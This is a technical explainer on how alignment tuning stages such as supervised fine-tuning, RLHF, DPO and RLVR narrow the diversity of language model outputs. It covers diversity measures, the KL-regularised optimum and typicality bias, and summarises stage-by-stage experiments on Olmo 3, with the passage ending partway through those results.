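# Alignment tuning and output diversity: what tuning costs, and whether to keep base models as well

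## How models are trained and tuned, and how diversity is measured

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers build one in two broad phases. First they train it on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next in a text, which produces a base model. Then they train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. This second phase is called alignment tuning, and it produces a tuned model, the kind behind ChatGPT and other assistants. Papers also call tuned models aligned, instruct or post-trained models.

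Tuned models are easier to use than base models and more often right, but they are also repetitive. Someone who asks one for a film recommendation several times will often get variations on the same few ideas, as Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) observe in *NoveltyBench*. Researchers call this mode collapse, meaning that the model concentrates its probability on one or a few answers when many would be acceptable. Does tuning remove something valuable, or does it mostly remove bad answers? If it does remove something valuable, is the loss large enough to justify keeping the base model as well?

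### From probabilities to text

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) describes this as a walk down a branching tree, where each token drawn closes off some paths and opens others.

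A base model learns a spread of continuations rather than a single answer because of its training objective. At each position in the training text, the model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose the words "my favourite fruit is the" occur a hundred times in that text, followed by "apple" sixty times, "mango" thirty times and "fig" ten times. A model that put nearly all its probability on "apple" would have a large loss on the other forty. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Real models only approximate this, and the earlier text shifts the probabilities, but the aim of pretraining is to reproduce the whole distribution. This aim also makes base models awkward to use. A base model may continue a question with another question, because lists of questions are common in ordinary text.

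Temperature is a setting that stretches or flattens the distribution before the draw. With temperature T, the sampling procedure replaces each probability pᵢ by

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the three fruits get about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they get about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the procedure picks the most probable token every time. Two other common settings exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, fig is excluded, and apple and mango are drawn with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

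Raising the temperature can reduce repetition, but setting it too high lowers quality. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, varied it from 0 to 2 on translation and summarisation. Quality stayed fairly stable up to a temperature of 1 and fell sharply above it. Some recent models don't let developers change the temperature. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 returns an error if a developer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, according to a notice reproduced in TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model*. The documentation of OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, lists the sampling settings as removed from Claude Opus 4.7.

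### The stages of tuning

The Allen Institute for AI has published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models as well as the finished ones, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps before any tuning. The developers pretrained the models on 5.5 to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering (midtraining), and then extended the models to long documents. To prepare the models for tuning, they deliberately included instructions and "thinking traces", step-by-step reasoning written out before an answer, in the midtraining data. Being a "base model" is therefore partly a matter of degree. Olmo 3 Base has only learned to predict text, but some of that text already resembles tuning data, so comparing the model with its tuned descendants may understate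 the total effect of turning a model into an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Its data are prompts paired with example answers, and its objective is the one used in pretraining, with the loss counted only on the answer. SFT therefore rewards resemblance to the examples, including whatever narrowness they have. For the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model the developers used about 2.3 million examples, whose reasoning came from just two other models, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

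Preference tuning needs a different kind of data: pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would choose. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained one reward model on about 64,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The quantity they then maximised was

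R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(tuned model ‖ reference model),

where x is the prompt, y the answer and RM the reward model's score. The reference model is the one from which the stage starts, here the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the tuned model's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable the tuned model makes them than the reference model does. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The weight β sets how tightly the penalty binds; Kirk and colleagues used 0.05.

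Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a reference model. Olmo 3 uses DPO, with roughly 200,000 pairs for the reasoning model.

The last stage in the Olmo recipe is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation of models, defines it as fine-tuning for domains where developers can construct prompts with verifiable answers. The data are problems, about 105,000 for Olmo 3, and need no example answers. A program checks the final number or runs the code against tests, and the model receives a reward if its answer passes. Ettinger and colleagues also extend this stage to general chat, where correctness is harder to check.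 Olmo 3 drops the KL penalty here, so nothing in the objective keeps the model close to its starting point.

These stages make models more capable. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 66.2% after SFT, 70.7% after DPO and 72.5% after RLVR, and a longer run of RLVR raised its score to 78.1%. Developers can also skip stages, as with one Olmo variant that goes straight from the base model to RLVR. The standard forms of preference tuning and RLVR reward each answer individually, so a model gets no extra reward for giving varied answers to the same prompt.

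### Wording, meaning and logic

A set of answers can vary in wording without varying in meaning. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked crowdworkers to answer the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set of replies includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful", which are different ways of saying that little happened. Another set also varies in meaning, with replies such as "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?"

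The oldest measures are based on wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the distinct n-gram score divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number. The three replies quoted from the first set contain eleven words, nine of them different, for a score of 0.82 on single words. The three from the second set score 1.0. By this measure the first set is nearly as diverse as the second, even though its three replies make the same point. Long texts repeat words more than short ones, so recent studies use an expectation-adjusted version, which divides by the number of different n-grams that random draws of the same length would produce.

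Researchers use sentence embeddings to measure how much answers differ in meaning. A separate neural network turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar content get similar embeddings. The usual score is one minus the cosine of the angle between two answers' embeddings, averaged over all pairs of answers. It is near 0 when the answers all mean much the same thing and near 1 when they have little in common.

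A third measure uses the logical relations between answers. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) used a classifier that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. Each contradiction between two answers adds 1 to the score, each entailment subtracts 1, and neutral pairs add nothing, so two contradictions, three neutral pairs and one entailment give a score of 1. The measure suits questions on which people take sides but makes little sense for computer code.

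Stasaski and Hearst compared these measures on two sets of 200 online conversations that Tevet and Berant had assembled. In the first set, a model wrote ten replies to each conversation at varying temperatures. In the second, people wrote five replies to each and were told to make the content either varied or uniform, but always to vary the wording. The figures are rank correlations between each measure and the temperature in the first set, or the content instruction in the second, where 1 is perfect agreement.

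| Measure | Temperature test | Content test |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Distance between embeddings | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Contradiction score | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Contradiction score weighted by the classifier's confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Human raters | 0.81 | 0.63 |

N-gram counts track changes in temperature closely but differences in content poorly. On the content test, the confidence intervals of the last four rows overlap, so their order means little. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature and similar settings mostly change a text's form rather than its meaning, which is a second reason to doubt that a higher temperature restores what tuning removes. Each measure misses something, so careful researchers use several, as Karouzos and colleagues do for the Olmo 3 models.

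### Counting answers

A count of distinct answers is easier to picture than a distance or a correlation, but it requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with the same plot and new character names therefore counts as the same answer. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, and used it to sort ten answers to each prompt into clusters. The score is the number of clusters. Their prompts include requests to name an African capital or to roll an imaginary twenty-sided die. On the 100 pairs held back for testing, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time, so small differences in score between models deserve some caution.

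A plain count also ignores how often each answer turns up. A model that says "apple" 98 times in a hundred, with one mango and one fig, produces three distinct answers, and so does a model that names each equally often. The effective number of answers corrects for this. It is the exponential of the entropy of the distribution:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

For the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three terms of the entropy are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230. They sum to 0.898, and the exponential of 0.898 is about 2.45, so the distribution is as uncertain as a choice among 2.45 equally likely answers. Three equally likely fruits would give exactly 3, and certainty would give 1. The number of effective answers rises with temperature, from 1.81 at T = 0.5 to 2.82 at T = 2.

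The idea comes from ecology, where it gives the effective number of species in a population. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted it to sets of texts or images that are only partly alike. They put the similarity of every pair into a table, divide it by the number of items, and take the exponential of the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, which summarise how many independent directions the set contains. Two wholly different answers count as 2, two identical answers count as 1, and two answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as about 1.75. Yang and colleagues apply the same formula to the tree of tokens, averaging the entropy per token before taking the exponential. This gives the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens at each step. A branching factor of 2 over ten tokens corresponds to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely texts.

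Effective numbers reflect added variety more clearly than average distance does. Suppose answers fall into equally common groups with nothing in common between them. The average distance is then the chance that a random pair differs, which is 0.5 with two groups, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight. It rises only slightly with the last doubling, while the Vendi Score goes from 2 to 4 to 8. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on data that varied in one respect at a time: the number of categories (variety), how evenly the items fill them (balance), or how unlike the categories are (disparity). Average pairwise distance, the most popular of the 21, did worse than several alternatives on all three. It is still the standard choice in studies of tuning, so the percentages of diversity loss they report are rough guides.

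Measures of this kind do not assess the quality of the answers. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out that a random set of sentences scores as diverse even on content-based measures, because it covers many topics. By contrast, human judges in Tevet and Berant's pilot experiments gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor quality until they were instructed to ignore quality.

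### One prompt, many prompts, many models

Diversity also depends on which answers go into the set. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured diversity in two ways. Per-input diversity is the score of the 16 answers to one prompt, averaged over the prompts. Across-input diversity is the score of a set of 500 answers, one from each prompt. A model can score low on one measure and high on the other. If it always names the apple when asked for a fruit and blue when asked for a colour, it has no per-input diversity, but its answers across prompts differ as much as the questions do. Another model might write a different poem every time but keep the same mood and metre whatever the subject, which would lower its across-input diversity. Unless a study states otherwise, its main figure for lost diversity usually concerns answers to one prompt.

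Researchers measure diversity across models separately, by giving the same prompt to systems from different developers and comparing the answers. A person whose assistant keeps giving the same answer can find variety by switching products only if the other systems answer differently. When all the systems give the same answer, a large population of users receives the same suggestion whichever assistant they choose.

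## Theory: why training for the highest-rated answer concentrates probability

Preference tuning and RLVR both make high-scoring answers more probable. How far should that process go? For the usual objective there is an exact answer. With the prompt held fixed, the objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Here π(y) is the tuned model's probability for the whole answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's, and R(y) is the reward.

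### The optimum

Since R(y) equals β ln exp(R(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

The quantities π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the tuned model. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so the objective is highest there. A perfectly trained model therefore multiplies each reference probability by exp(R/β) and rescales. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* proposes reading it that way, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

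DPO has the same optimum but uses a different method to reach it. Solving the formula for the reward gives R(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z, and the Z term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. DPO can therefore fit the model's probabilities directly to the raters' choices.

Z also cancels in the odds between any two answers a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((R(a) − R(b))/β).

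Most of the theory of diversity loss follows from this one line.

### Ties, small gaps and split votes

Suppose a model asked for a fruit outputs apple with probability 0.30, mango with 0.15 and fig with 0.05, and gives an unusable answer the other half of the time. A program scores any fruit 1 and anything else 0. At β = 0.05, the odds of each fruit against an unusable answer rise by a factor of exp(20), about 485 million, so the probability of an unusable answer falls almost to zero. The probabilities of apple, mango and fig become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Fig is twice as probable as before, but still a sixth as probable as apple.

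*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that changing β doesn't affect the relative probability of two answers with equal rewards, because the rewards cancel. This matters for RLVR, where every correct answer usually earns the same reward. An unusual but valid proof stays as rare, relative to the standard one, as it was in the reference model.

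Unequal rewards have much larger effects. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used for summaries, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. If apple scores 0.1 more than the other two fruits, the probabilities move from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02, and the effective number of answers falls from 2.45 to 1.39. If fig gets the extra 0.1 instead, the probabilities become 0.37, 0.18 and 0.45, and the effective number rises to 2.82. So rewards can also spread probability if they favour rare answers by about the right amount. That range is narrow, since a gap of 0.09 makes fig as probable as apple and a gap of 0.2 gives fig 86% of the total.

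GX-Chen and colleagues describe β as controlling whether the model favours common answers with lower rewards or rare answers with higher ones. They checked this in a simulation with 100 possible tokens and two high-reward regions, a common one scoring 0.75 and a rarer one scoring 1.0. According to the formula, the preference should switch at a β of about 0.13. The simulated model favoured the common region at 0.15 and the rare one at 0.10. The researchers note that developers commonly set β as low as 0.001. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(100), roughly 2.7 × 10⁴³, so in practice the model never gives the lower-scoring answer.

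Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer. A gap of 0.1 therefore means that about 52.5% of raters prefer the first answer. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. With β = 1, tuning would multiply the model's odds of A against B by 1.5, matching the raters' odds. With β = 0.05, it multiplies them by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The tuned model therefore favors A far more strongly than the raters do, even if the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly.

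Without a penalty (β = 0), the objective is just the average reward. If one answer scores highest, the optimum gives it all the probability. If several answers tie for the top score, every way of dividing the probability among them gives the same average reward, including putting it all on apple, so the objective allows collapse but doesn't require it. This applies to Olmo 3's RLVR stage, which has no KL penalty.

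### Reversing the penalty

A popular explanation for diversity loss is the direction of the KL penalty. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the tuned model's answers, so dropping an answer the reference model sometimes gives adds little to the penalty. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and becomes infinite if the tuned model drops any of them entirely. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering", and some researchers have switched to forward KL, hoping to keep more variety.

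GX-Chen and colleagues show that the textbook intuition carries over badly to reward training. It holds when the model is too simple to match its target, for instance when a single bell curve has to approximate two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to fit either kind of target closely, so what matters is the shape of the target. With a forward penalty the optimum is

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

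where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. (The formula assumes that the reference model can already produce some of the best answers.) Equal rewards give equal denominators, so the reference proportions again survive unchanged.

Unequal rewards still concentrate probability under forward KL, though less than under reverse KL. In the fruit example, with apple ahead by 0.1 and β = 0.05, the forward penalty gives probabilities of 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04, compared with 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02 for the reverse penalty. At β = 0.001, the forward penalty gives apple 99.6%. The remaining 0.4% is far more than reverse KL would leave, but a user who asked ten times would still be unlikely to see another fruit.

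GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings make the target narrow by construction, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. However, they count a target as diverse only if every high-reward answer has high probability. If apple and fig are both good answers, a model that says apple six tenths of the time and fig one tenth fails this standard. When good answers have equal rewards, the optimum is exactly as varied among them as the reference model was. The objective then neither adds nor removes variety among those answers, so equal rewards alone cannot explain why a tuned model would be narrower among them than its reference model.

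### The path to the optimum

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that the optimum does not fully explain the concentration. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to answer with a random choice of 1 or 2, and gave either number a reward of 1 if the format was right. At the optimum, the ratio of 1s to 2s would have stayed where it started. They tried a range of values of β and several random seeds, and in all but one of the runs the model ended up giving a single number. Most runs settled on 1, which the model already favoured before training. The formula gives the same ratio for every run, so runs that settled on opposite numbers cannot all have reached the optimum.

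Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. They strip the problem down to a choice among outcomes. Each outcome i has a score zᵢ, and its probability pᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all such terms. Training moves each score in the direction that raises the average reward. Working out that direction gives

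dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ aᵢ,

where aᵢ, the advantage, is the outcome's reward minus the current average. The log of the odds between two outcomes is the difference between their scores, so

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ.

The factor pᵢ appears because the model learns only from answers it produces during training, so a common answer is reinforced more often than a rare one. In the fruit example from the start, apple has a probability of 0.30, mango 0.15 and fig 0.05, and unusable answers make up the rest. The average reward is 0.5, so every fruit has an advantage of 0.5. Apple's score rises at a rate of 0.15, mango's at 0.075 and fig's at 0.025. Apple pulls ahead even though all three are equally good, and its lead widens as its probability grows. Sinha and colleagues call this a rich-get-richer loop and argue that it makes collapse inevitable.

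The equation supports a somewhat weaker claim. If every outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the scores would change only through the randomness of sampling. The loop therefore depends on there being some worse answers. As those disappear, the average reward approaches the maximum and the advantages shrink, so the drift slows, whereas the paper suggests that it grows exponentially. The derivation also leaves out the KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues regard the penalty as merely opposing collapse, but with a positive β the objective is still highest when equally rewarded answers keep their reference proportions. A penalised run that collapses among such answers has missed this optimum, perhaps because the penalty was too weak to overcome the drift and the noise.

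A grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues suggests that this happens easily in practice. A program moves through a grid to one of two end points with identical rewards, but 35 paths lead to A and only 7 lead to B. If every path were equally probable, the program would reach A five times in six. The researchers trained it with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of a group, and added a bonus for keeping its choices spread out. The program found both end points early in training, but by the end it went to A nearly 100% of the time. When they divided each reward by how often its end point came up in the group, A and B kept similar shares, which is good evidence that the collapse happened because the program reached A more often than B.

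Like the grid, language offers many paths to the same answer. If a model can tell a familiar plot in thousands of ways but an odd one in only a few, the familiar plot starts with an advantage, even when a reader would enjoy both equally. The grid is a toy example, though, and doesn't show how strong this effect is in a large model.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

So far the rewards have been accurate. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human ratings add a further push towards common answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and that they judge easily processed text to be truer and better. If raters carry this tendency into their work, they will favour conventional answers over equally good unusual ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

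R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y),

where R_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The reference model's log probability stands in for familiarity; they use a base model for this, because it has learned what ordinary text looks like.

Putting this reward into the optimum turns the bias into a power. The factor exp(α ln π_ref(y)/β) equals π_ref(y)^(α/β), and multiplying it by the π_ref(y) already in the formula gives

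π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(R_true(y)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Among equally useful answers only the first factor varies, so tuning raises their reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. For the three fruits, squaring gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which sum to 0.46. Dividing by that sum gives the second row below.

| Bias α | Power | Apple | Mango | Fig | Effective number |
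|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.45 |
| β | 2 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.81 |
| 3β | 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 1.26 |

Unlike the result for equal rewards, this one explains how a model can become narrower than its reference among equally good answers. The arithmetic is the same as for lowering the temperature, so a power of 2 matches a temperature of 0.5. But raising the temperature afterwards doesn't simply undo the narrowing, because it also flattens the differences in probability that reflect real usefulness, which makes bad answers more likely again.

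To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed each answer's average log probability per token under two large base models. A regression showed that the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly smaller estimates, between 0.46 and 0.49.

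They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was more probable in 54% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. This test is weaker evidence of bias because it does not hold correctness constant, and better answers may well be more probable for reasons other than bias. One of the four datasets also contains GPT-4's judgements rather than people's. Even in HelpSteer, equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. If clear writing is also more predictable, part of the estimated α reflects quality rather than bias.

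The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate of α = 0.57 applies to the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the same preference corresponds to a whole-answer α of only 0.0057. With β = 0.05, that gives a power of about 1.11, and the probabilities of the three fruits would be 0.63, 0.29 and 0.09, almost unchanged. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula would wrongly give a power of 12.4 and an almost total collapse. The HelpSteer result supports the existence of a typicality bias, but it leaves open whether the bias is a major or minor cause of mode collapse. It also provides no evidence about RLVR on mathematics or code, where a program awards the reward instead of a rater.

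### Where the theory stops

With a positive KL penalty, the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce, because the factor exp(R/β) is never zero. The optimum therefore never collapses onto one answer unless the reference model gives only one. This guarantees little when an answer's probability can be as low as one in 10⁴³, but when β is moderate and the gaps in reward are small, the optimum keeps a good deal of variety. The optimum is also unique, because the penalty makes the objective strongly concave. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses this property.

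Juneja and colleagues caution that training may not reach the optimum described by the formulas above. The objective has a single peak as a function of the probabilities, but developers adjust a network's internal weights, and as a function of those weights the objective is much more irregular. Developers also stop training long before it could reach the peak, which often helps preserve diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with two standard algorithms and saw only a slight narrowing by the time training stopped, even though the target was narrow. The average number of distinct answers per prompt went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and to 3.88 with the other, but the standard errors are about 0.25, so these differences could easily be chance. Variety in meaning, measured by embeddings, fell from 0.22 to 0.19, while variety in wording rose.

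So the optimum is a poor predictor of how much diversity a particular model will lose, but it is more useful for predicting the direction of change. A lower β, larger gaps in reward or a stronger typicality bias should all make the diversity loss worse as training continues. The optimum does not apply to supervised fine-tuning, which uses neither a reward nor a KL penalty.

### Why example answers narrow a model

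SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so it also pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. But a typical SFT dataset has only one answer per prompt, so that answer's frequency is 100%, and a model that matched the data would always give that answer. *SED-SFT* (2026) describes the loss as driving the model quickly along the single given path.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works through one step of this process. Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the example answer contains the third. The loss changes the tokens' scores by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. Every other token's score falls in proportion to its probability, so the most plausible alternatives fall the most. If the example is "I like coffee", the step makes "tea" less probable, although "tea"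 would also have been a good ending. Applying these changes in full moves the probabilities to about 0.26, 0.22, 0.43 and 0.09. The next step pushes the scores in the same directions, and the loss keeps doing so until the third token has all the probability.

If the data had several different answers to each prompt, their pushes on the model would balance once its probabilities matched the answers' proportions. The problem therefore comes partly from the loss function and partly from having too few examples per prompt. Real models don't collapse completely at this stage because training is short and they apply what they learn from one prompt to similar ones. For example, a model trained on many requests for stories, each answered differently, learns something about how stories vary.

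However, a model learns only the variety that its fine-tuning examples contain. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can lose range. The model can fail to pick up rare patterns in a small dataset because common ones dominate training. It can also forget continuations it learned in pretraining that don't appear in the examples. Fitting the examples carefully would solve only the first problem. For instance, even if the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model fit its examples perfectly, it would reproduce only the range of the two models that generated the reasoning in them.

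Diversity lost during SFT carries over into preference tuning, because the reference model for preference tuning is usually the SFT model rather than the base model. If SFT has cut fig from one answer in ten to one in a hundred, the KL penalty in preference tuning keeps it close to one in a hundred.

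## Experiments that track diversity through each stage of tuning

### The 2022 dispute over RLHF

The search for the stage of tuning that narrows a model's output began with a mistake about how OpenAI had trained one of its models. In 2022 a researcher who writes as Janus described the odd behaviour of text-davinci-002, a tuned model that OpenAI then offered to developers. When Janus asked it "are bugs real?", it repeatedly answered that there is no one answer to this question. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci, an older base model, spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed the answers about bugs, and at 1.9 they became nonsense.

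OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model, though Janus and many others who wrote about it had assumed that RLHF was the cause. Janus's correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), explains that OpenAI had used a "similar but slightly different" method with the same human feedback. Commenters on the correction pointed to a description OpenAI had just released. The method was supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account and adds that OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003.

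RLHF may still have had an indirect effect. Jan Leike of OpenAI told one commenter that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, supervised training on their outputs could have passed on a loss of diversity that RLHF had caused. Outsiders couldn't check this, because OpenAI didn't say how it had trained the earlier models.

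In 2023 researchers at Conjecture, the AI safety company where Janus had done the original work, compared three related OpenAI models: the base model code-davinci-002, the supervised text-davinci-002 and the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. On Janus's random-number prompt, the RLHF model did not settle on 97. On a reworded version, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, and there was no consistent order across four prompts. The researchers concluded that RLHF was not specially to blame, but their evidence was thin because it came mostly from a few prompts and the probabilities of a single number. One commenter objected that a model can have many options at each word and still end every story the same way, and gave the example of an OpenAI model that had been trained too hard to write cheerful text and whose stories all ended up at a wedding party. Researchers have to compare whole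 answers to detect that kind of sameness.

### The first controlled comparisons

Kirk and colleagues compared whole answers, using models whose training they knew. For the summarisation test, they took the base model LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries (the SFT model), and then applied RLHF. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less than the SFT model's, in both wording and embedding distance. Their contradiction scores did not differ meaningfully, perhaps because there is little room for summaries of one post to contradict each other. RLHF also reduced variety across different posts, but by much less.

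Kirk and colleagues tested whether the reward model or the reinforcement learning was responsible for the loss of diversity. They sampled 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Across posts, these summaries were about as varied in wording and embedding distance as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so. Selecting for high reward alone therefore did not make summaries of different posts more alike, which suggests that the reinforcement learning did. The test did not cover repeated summaries of the same post, where the loss of diversity was largest.

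Increasing the KL penalty lowered both quality and the variety of answers to the same prompt, although in theory a larger penalty should preserve more variety.

The results have two limits. In early tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that their measures worked poorly on long answers, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. They also compared RLHF only with SFT, not with the base model, so the study can't show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

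In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony and colleagues trained a series of models in a controlled set-up and measured each step of tuning. They distinguished the spread of the next-token probabilities from the variety of the finished texts, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. *SED-SFT* later cited the paper for the claim that SFT causes mode collapse, whereas Karouzos and colleagues cited it for the claim that the reward step is responsible in creative tasks.

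### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed stage-by-stage study, on 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One is the base model. Three come from the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested the model after each stage. The other six versions, called RL-Zero, were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, using rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or general chat.

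The researchers tested every version on 15 tasks: three in summarisation, three in code, four in mathematics and factual questions, two in following instructions, one in story writing, and two that include contested topics. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt, for 500 prompts on most tasks. They removed the written reasoning before measuring, so the scores cover only the final answers. The table shows the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

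| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 | skipped |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | skipped |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Kept at the end | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Think and Instruct were tuned with the same three methods in the same order, but their largest losses of diversity came at different stages. Nearly all of Think's loss came during SFT, while Instruct lost a good deal more during DPO.

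The −38 for Instruct is the combined result of two rounds of SFT. The developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model that had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. That first round had left only 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's SFT, on different data, then raised this to 62%.

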